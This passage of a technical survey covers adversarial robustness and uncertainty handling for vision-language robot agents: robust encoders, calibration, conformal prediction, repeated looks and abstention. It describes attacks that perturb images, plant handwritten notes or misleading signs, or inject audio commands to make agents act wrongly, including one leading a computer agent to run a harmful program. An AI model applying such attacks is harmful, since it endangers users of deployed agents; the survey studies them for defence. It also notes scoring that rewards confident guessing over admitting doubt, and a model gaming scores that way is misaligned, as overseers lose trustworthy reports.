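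Adversarial training exposes a model to such pictures while it learns. In general form, it looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

where x is a picture, y the right output, L the loss and δ a change of at most ε to any color value. The inner part stands for the most damaging change within that limit, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the damage.

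FARE, a well-known robust encoder, starts from CLIP and trains on altered pictures while keeping its vectors close to CLIP's original ones, so engineers can put it into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest. In June 2026, Malik, Naseer and Khan argued in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that staying close to CLIP limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead trained LLaVA-1.5-7B around an encoder that had learned from altered pictures and captions on a much larger scale. In a further version, they also trained the connector and language model on altered pictures.

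The table compares these models under attack by someone who has full access to the weights and can change each color value by up to 8. Caption scores measure agreement with human captions (CIDEr, averaged over two datasets), and answer scores are the percentage of questions about pictures answered correctly.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions: no attack | Standard attack | Strongest attack | Answers: no attack | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
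|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| Same, with further training of the whole model's other parts | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

FARE helped against the standard attack, but under the strongest attack its caption score fell by another two-thirds and its answer score by nearly half. It also partly resisted attempts to force a specific caption when the limit was 4, but most of these attempts succeeded when the limit was 8. The FARE scores come from a version that Malik and colleagues retrained for larger pictures, so the original's scores may differ.

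The new method did much better under attack but worse on unaltered pictures. In its most robust form, it lowered the caption score on those pictures from 100.3 to 92.1 and the answer score from 54.5 to 49.4. Even this version lost about 40 percent of its correct answers under the strongest attack. Without an attack, FARE reduced accuracy most on questions that required reading text in the picture, from 42.9 to 31.0 percent. The large-scale encoder scored 39.0 percent on the same questions, a difference that would matter for an agent that reads signs or screens.

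When Malik and colleagues kept ordinary CLIP and trained only the connector and language model on altered pictures, the answer score under the strongest attack stayed at zero, and the score without an attack fell to 36.5 percent. The weakness to these attacks seems to lie mainly in the encoder, although errors on everyday photographs may often come from a language model that fails to use accurate information from the encoder.

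The researchers also tried adding random noise to each picture before it reached ordinary CLIP. This disturbed the attacker's changes more than the picture's content and raised scores under attack to about the level of the robust models. The improvement remained when the attacker expected noise, but the researchers warn that it doesn't extend to an attacker who knows everything about the system and can adapt to it.

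An encoder that resists faint changes to an image may still be fooled by a handwritten note, which is a large and visible change. *Dyslexify* (2025) defends against written labels by suppressing the parts of CLIP that respond to text, without retraining. Iranmanesh and Liu report that this reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them. The method also suits only some agents, since a robot that has to tell salt from sugar may need to read the jar.

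### Attacks through sound

An altered recording could affect a speech-driven agent in the same ways, by adding a command nobody spoke or removing a word such as "stop". Schlarmann and Hein cite a 2023 study that attacked models through pictures and sound. The study did not limit the size of the changes, so a user might have noticed them. If the agent uses Whisper in a cascade, the false command would appear in the transcript, where the owner could find it afterward, but nothing would distinguish it from a real command when it reached the planner. A model that takes audio vectors directly might leave no such record. A voice activity detector would offer little protection if the altered sound contained real speech. Wu and colleagues' λ would also apply to audio, as the share of transcripts that serve the attacker's goal, but they measured it only for pictures and text.

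### Are closed models and physical settings safer?

Many of these experiments assume an attacker who has the model's weights, or a simulator whose conditions favor the attack. A deployed agent may use a closed model, and a physical robot sees objects from changing angles and in changing light. There is good evidence that faint changes to a picture often fail on a model the attacker didn't prepare them for. In Wu and colleagues' tests, attacks on GPT-4o without captions succeeded in only 10 percent of tasks.

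Aichberger and colleagues found a similar limit in attacks on agents that operate a Windows computer. They altered an image covering about a seventh of the screen to make the agent run a harmful program. The attack succeeded at least nine times in ten on the three Llama 3.2 models they had designed it for, even with requests and screen layouts they hadn't used to design it, but it failed on a fourth Llama 3.2 model.

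A closed planner gains less from this if it relies on an open component, as the λ of 0.92 from captioner to planner shows. One attack may also work on several models if their encoders share weaknesses. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can reach many people. Aichberger and colleagues point out that if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers.

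The argument is weaker for written words. An attacker doesn't need a model's weights to write a misleading note, and any model that can read may respond to it. Westerhoff and colleagues' handwritten notes, photographed on nine smartphones, lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 8.2 points and GPT-4o's by 2.7. Physical conditions don't reliably prevent such attacks either. Iranmanesh and Liu cite the CHAI study, in which misleading signs succeeded in more than 87 percent of experiments with real robotic vehicles. The designers of those signs had carefully chosen both the wording and the appearance, so an improvised note would probably succeed less often.

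## Confidence, second looks and abstention as remedies

Every encoder makes mistakes, even when nobody is attacking it. If each label came with a reliable probability, the planner could use it to decide whether to act, look again, ask its user or do nothing.

### When to act

Let p be the probability that an action is right, G the gain if it is right and H the cost if it is wrong. If doing nothing is worth zero, acting is better when

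pG − (1 − p)H > 0, or p > H / (G + H)

Suppose bringing the glass is worth 1 to the robot's owner and bringing the wrong object is worth −9. The probability threshold for acting is then 0.9. In the earlier CLIP example, "glass" had a probability of 0.88, so acting on it would have an average value of 0.88 − 0.12 × 9 = −0.20. If bringing the wrong object were worth −1 instead, the threshold would be 0.5, and the robot should act on the same label. A single confidence cutoff for a detector therefore can't suit every decision that uses its output.

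The robot can look again instead of giving up at 0.88 confidence. Suppose the object is either the glass or a mug, and an independent second look identifies either one correctly nine times out of ten. The probability that the second look gives "glass" again is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 ≈ 0.80, and the label is then about 98.5 percent likely to be right. If the robot acts only in that case, the average value is 0.88 × 0.9 − 9 × 0.12 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68, compared with zero for doing nothing. The second look is worthwhile if the value of the time and effort it takes is less than 0.68.

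In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (Velez, Hemann and colleagues, 2014), a robot that mapped doors and signs chose routes to minimize the sum of a travel penalty and the expected penalty for wrongly accepting or rejecting a detection. *CommCP* (2026), a system for teams of robots that answer questions about their surroundings, uses a simpler rule. A robot multiplies the probability of each answer by the model's probability that the current view is enough to answer the question. It keeps exploring until exactly one product passes a set threshold.

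The p in the formula is the probability that the action is right, and an action can be right even when a label is doubtful. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates this kind of probability, the chance that a whole task will succeed, for models that turn pictures and instructions into robot movements.

### Why a softmax score isn't a probability of being right

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the labels it gives a probability of 0.88, 88 percent should be correct. The common measure, which *Prompting without Panic* (2025) applies to CLIP, is the expected calibration error. It sorts labels into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

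ECE = Σ (n / N) · |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of labels in a bin, and N is the total number of labels. If a bin has an average confidence of 0.90 and 75 percent of its labels are right, its gap is 0.15.

A softmax score doesn't have to match the model's accuracy. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) notes that CLIP learned its scale of about 100 during pretraining, so the scale wasn't fitted to the share of correct labels in a particular kitchen. With the cosines from the earlier example (0.28, 0.26 and 0.21), a scale of 50 gives "glass" a probability of 0.72, a scale of 100 gives 0.88, and a scale of 200 gives 0.98. The label is "glass" each time, but the robot would act only at a scale of 200. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) proves that, in general, changing the scale can move the probabilities anywhere from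 equal to nearly certain without changing the answer.

Engineers can correct the scale with temperature scaling, which divides each score by a number T before the softmax. They choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable on a set of labeled pictures. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), this is the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a trained model, and it can't reduce accuracy because it doesn't change the ranking of the labels.

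A single temperature T can't correct every kind of misplaced confidence. If the engineer forgot to list the glass, "mug" would still get 0.92 at a scale of 50, above the robot's threshold. The method's effect also depends on the encoder. In *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of labeling people's postures, one temperature brought the confidence of CLIP-style models closer to their accuracy but worked less well for SigLIP, which scores each phrase separately.

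Good calibration isn't enough either. A detector that gave every label a confidence of 0.9 and was right 90 percent of the time would have no calibration error, but its scores couldn't help the robot decide which labels to check.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the planner a set of possible labels, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right one. It has four steps:

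1. Collect n labeled pictures that the model didn't train on.
2. For each picture, compute the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the true label. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores. Let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. For a new picture, keep every label whose own value of 1 − p is at most q.

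With 99 pictures and an error rate of 10 percent, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.90, the robot keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.10. In the kitchen example, that leaves both "glass" and "mug", so the robot should look again or ask. If the 90th score is 0.80, only "glass" remains.

The guarantee is

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new picture and the n calibration pictures are equally likely to have come in any order. The new picture's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets. *CPNav* (2026) uses the method for robot navigation partly because it works with any trained model and needs no access to the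 weights. According to the paper, earlier navigation systems treated the output of vision-language models as true, so overconfident scores misled them.

Exchangeability often fails for robots. An engineer may collect the calibration pictures by day and run the robot at night, or an attacker may deliberately break the assumption with a sticker. The guarantee also holds only on average over all pictures. If 80 percent of the pictures come from bright rooms and the rest from dim ones, the sets could contain the right label 98 percent of the time in bright rooms and only 58 percent of the time in dim rooms, and the average would still be 90 percent. Even when the guarantee holds, fewer than 90 percent of the sets with a single label may be right, and those are the sets a robot would act on.

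### Uncertain scenes and uncertain plans

A second look is useful only if the doubt concerns the scene. Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, computed separate confidence scores for the scene and the plan. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, with its CLIP encoder, to write driving instructions such as how to turn left at a traffic light. They calibrated the scene score on 542 pictures from a driving simulator. For the plan score, they asked the model whether its instructions obeyed ten safety rules, such as waiting for pedestrians. They calibrated the model's probability of answering "yes" using instructions that a verification program had checked against the rules.

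For both scores, higher means more certain. If the scene score was below 0.7, the system took a new picture after turning the camera, switching to another camera or waiting briefly. The researchers also trained the language model on instructions that had passed the verification program. The table gives averages for 50 real driving scenes.

| System | Scene score | Plan score | Probability of obeying the rules |
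|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one look | 0.842 | 0.279 | — |
| Original model, second looks | 0.936 | 0.306 | 0.316 |
| Trained on checked plans, second looks | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| Same, with uncertain pictures left out of training | 0.936 | 0.955 | 0.959 |

Second looks barely improved the plan score, while training the language model more than tripled it. A sharper picture would probably not have fixed the original model's plan in one scene, where the researchers asked it to turn right at a stop sign that wasn't there while pedestrians were crossing. The model wrote that the driver should pay attention to the sign and then turn.

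The scene score is weaker evidence than the other columns. The system kept taking pictures until the score passed 0.7, so the average had to rise whether or not the model read the scenes more accurately. The score also isn't the probability that a particular label is right. Bhatt and colleagues reversed the usual procedure and found, for each picture, the error rate at which only the top label would remain in the set, but the standard guarantee requires choosing the error rate before seeing the picture. If the true label had a probability above 0.49 in 95 percent of the calibration pictures, a new picture split 0.50 to 0.49 between two labels would get a scene score of 0.95, although the choice between them might be little better than chance.

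Finally, the researchers tested refusing plans with a plan score below 0.7. The trained model broke a rule in 4 of the 50 scenes, and all four plans fell below the threshold, so refusing them cut violations from 8 percent to zero. But refusing all 50 plans would also have produced zero violations, so the number of good plans refused matters too. The sample is also so small that, even if the system carried out all 46 good plans, zero violations would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

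### Planning when to look

In the systems described so far, a low score triggers another look. A planner can instead treat looking as one of its actions and choose it when a missing fact matters to the goal. In *Seeing is Believing*, Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model mark each fact as true, false or unknown. If the robot has to throw away empty cups but can't see into one from the side, "the cup is empty" is unknown, and the planner can add a look from above to its plan.

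A conventional planner is designed for actions with one result, but checking whether a cup is full has two possible results. Zhao and colleagues split the check into two imaginary actions, one that finds the cup empty and one that finds it full. The planner assumes whichever result helps reach the goal, and it makes a new plan if the robot finds the other.

They compared this design with three others on tasks that combined real photographs with simulated actions. All four used GPT-4o, and each ran ten times per task. The table gives success rates.

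| Design | Move cups in plain view | Empty a closed drawer | Weigh sealed boxes and discard empty ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o plans from the pictures | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o captions the pictures, then plans from the text | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o labels facts true or false, then plans from them | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Labels include "unknown", and a symbolic planner plans | 100% | 80% | 70% |

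In the first task, the robot already had all the information it needed. The caption design always succeeded but took about twice as many steps as necessary, partly because it kept making unnecessary checks. The belief-based planner took the shortest route, but it also replaced GPT-4o's planning with a search program, so the results don't show how much of its lead came from the "unknown" label.

The design also treats observations as correct. The planner can schedule a look only to settle a fact marked unknown, and a known fact never becomes unknown again. If the model wrongly marks a full cup as empty, the planner won't schedule another look to check. A later picture taken for another purpose could still correct the mistake.

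Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty*, keep probabilities instead of three labels. They ask GPT-4.1 whether a fact is true and read the probabilities of "true", "false" and "null", which stands for too little evidence. If "null" is the most likely, they set p to 0.5. Otherwise, p is the share of "true" in the total for "true" and "false". They then update the belief β with

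log(β / (1 − β)) ← log(β / (1 − β)) + log(p / (1 − p))

Confidence in a fact rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after one look with p = 0.8, and to 0.94 after a second such look. A look with p = 0.5 leaves it unchanged.

The software then finds the smallest group of possible situations whose total probability reaches a threshold, and looks for one plan that works in all of them. Suppose a bowl is in the cabinet with probability 0.6, on the counter with probability 0.35 and somewhere else with probability 0.05. With a threshold of 0.9, the plan has to work whether the bowl is in the cabinet or on the counter. In Azran and colleagues' version of this task, the robot opens the cabinet before reaching for the bowl, which works in both cases. The robot makes a new plan if its belief differs too much from the one used to make the current plan, if the next action might be impossible, or if it finishes the plan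 without reaching the goal.

This planner doesn't choose looks for the information they would provide, and the researchers leave that for future work. They report two household examples and no success rates. They also prove that the robot will eventually find a plan that works from the true situation if, whenever the model can judge a fact, it gives the right answer more probability than the wrong one. That condition fails in one of their examples, where the model wrongly identifies a book on a table as being in the robot's gripper. It would also fail for a glass that looks like a vase from every angle, and more looks would increase the robot's confidence in the wrong name.

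### The limit of repeated looks

If an encoder is wrong 10 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three looks is wrong with a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If the three looks always share the same error, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, as often as a single look. Real errors lie between fully shared and fully independent. Suppose the looks share one outcome half the time and are independent otherwise. Three looks then reduce the error to 6.4 percent and five to about 5.4 percent, but no number of looks gets it below 5 percent.

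Repeated looks can also produce false confidence. With Azran and colleagues' update rule, one frame with p = 0.88 raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.88. A second, nearly identical frame raises it to 0.98, above the 0.9 threshold, although the robot has learned almost nothing new. *Matisse* (2026), a system that chooses camera views for building 3D models, has the same weakness. It limits how much evidence can accumulate and favors views that are farther apart, but it doesn't model how errors in different views are related.

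Velez and colleagues point out that a stationary robot facing an unchanging scene should expect no new information after a handful of pictures. Their software learned a model of how a detector's responses at nearby positions depended on one another, and used it to send the robot to places where another look was likely to be informative. This improved the detection of doors and text in simulation and in trials with a real robot.

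Different views can also be hard to combine. In *More Views, More Problems?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2026) moved a camera on a robot arm around real tools and 3D-printed copies. They had Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4.1 describe each view, then compared the descriptions with correct ones. For Qwen2.5-VL, the best view scored higher than a fixed view from above for up to 70 percent of the real tools. For example, it recognized metal tweezers from the best view but called them tongs from above.

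A robot couldn't use this method to pick a view, because finding the best one required scores based on the correct descriptions, which a robot wouldn't have. The average score over all views was often lower than the score from the fixed overhead view, so a typical extra view was often worse than the fixed one. These averages don't test a method for merging views.

Tavella and colleagues tested merging separately by having GPT-4.1 combine the descriptions into one. The merged description was usually better than the average single-view description but worse than the best one. For real tools, merging could add detail, for example by changing "red and yellow pliers" to "insulated combination pliers". It often failed on the printed copies, which lacked the original colors and materials. The merged description of a wing nut was "Black three-blade boat propeller". A language model that reads only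 the descriptions cannot check them against the images, so it can combine several poor guesses into a precise but wrong answer.

### Deleting doubtful objects and declining requests

The simplest use of confidence is to remove doubtful objects before the planner reads the list. Xu and Sankar tried this with their campus robot, whose software marks some detections as uncertain. Deleting the marked detections lowered the 7B text model's question-answering accuracy by 0.012. Deleting exactly the detections that matched no real object would have raised it by 0.059. False detections therefore reduce accuracy considerably, but the robot's uncertainty marks did not identify them reliably enough for deletion to help.

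One of their published object lists suggests why. It contains 21 objects, 12 of them marked uncertain, including every bench, door and tree. Deleting the uncertain ones would remove whole categories from the planner's input. The question for that scene was about a railing, which the detectors had missed. Confidence marks can't help with a missed object, because it has no entry to mark.

An agent can also decline the whole request. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested this with 1,250 pictures and 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given. For example, an instruction might ask for a rubber duck that isn't there, or for "the wooden block" when there are several. Without special prompting, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, but it declined or asked for clarification in only 39.0 percent of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for planning robot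 actions, did so in 16.5 percent. Better prompting raised its rate to 93.6 percent.

Every instruction in the set calls for abstention, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether the robot would still bring a glass that was in plain view. Some instructions, such as one to hand over a block without touching it, also have nothing to do with doubtful perception. The instructions are based on Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions of the pictures, so some of its visual mistakes may have ended up in the test.

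Common scoring methods may encourage guessing. If a wrong answer scores no worse than declining, H is zero, and so is the threshold for acting. *HumblePRM* (2026) cites evidence that confident guesses usually outscore admissions of uncertainty under such scoring. The paper instead trains models with separate rewards for reading the picture correctly and for expressing the right amount of confidence. The models declined ambiguous pictures considerably more often, and their accuracy on clear ones was about the same as with ordinary training.

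### Compared with better encoders and planners

The robot needs a better encoder or a different sensor to correct errors that persist from one look to the next, and a robust encoder to withstand faint deliberate changes to a picture. If the planner ignores pedestrians that are clearly visible, it needs better training. In Bhatt and colleagues' experiment, training the planner helped far more than second looks did. In Xu and Sankar's, training the 3B text model on the task added 7.2 points, while moving to a 7B model without that training added 2.2. Deleting every false detection and no true ones would have added 5.9 points at 7B, but no available confidence score could achieve that.

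These remedies also take time. Three looks with Xu and Sankar's detectors take nearly three seconds, not counting any time the robot spends moving to a new position. That delay is acceptable before the robot throws away a document, but not while a child is running toward it. For actions that are easy to undo, acting and then checking the result may be faster.

Asking the user can avoid errors that every look shares, but it costs her attention. If a question costs q and the answer is always right, asking is better than acting when

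q < (1 − p)(G + H)

With G = 1 and H = 9, a robot that is 95 percent sure should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 0.5. But if it asks every time, about 19 out of 20 questions will be needless. Users may stop reading the questions or approve everything, which would make their answers less reliable and invalidate the calculation. A robot can avoid some of these questions by asking only when the possible labels lead to different actions. For example, it doesn't need to ask whether the object beside the glass is a bowl or a plate if it would act the same way in either case.

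Doing nothing can also cause harm. If that harm is D, the threshold for acting falls to (H − D) / (G + H). With G = 1, H = 9 and D = 4, the threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.9. A speech filter that discards a doubtful "stop" also abstains, and ignoring that word can do far more harm than stopping for no reason. A robot should therefore stop even when its confidence that someone said "stop" is low, but require much higher confidence in a command to start moving.
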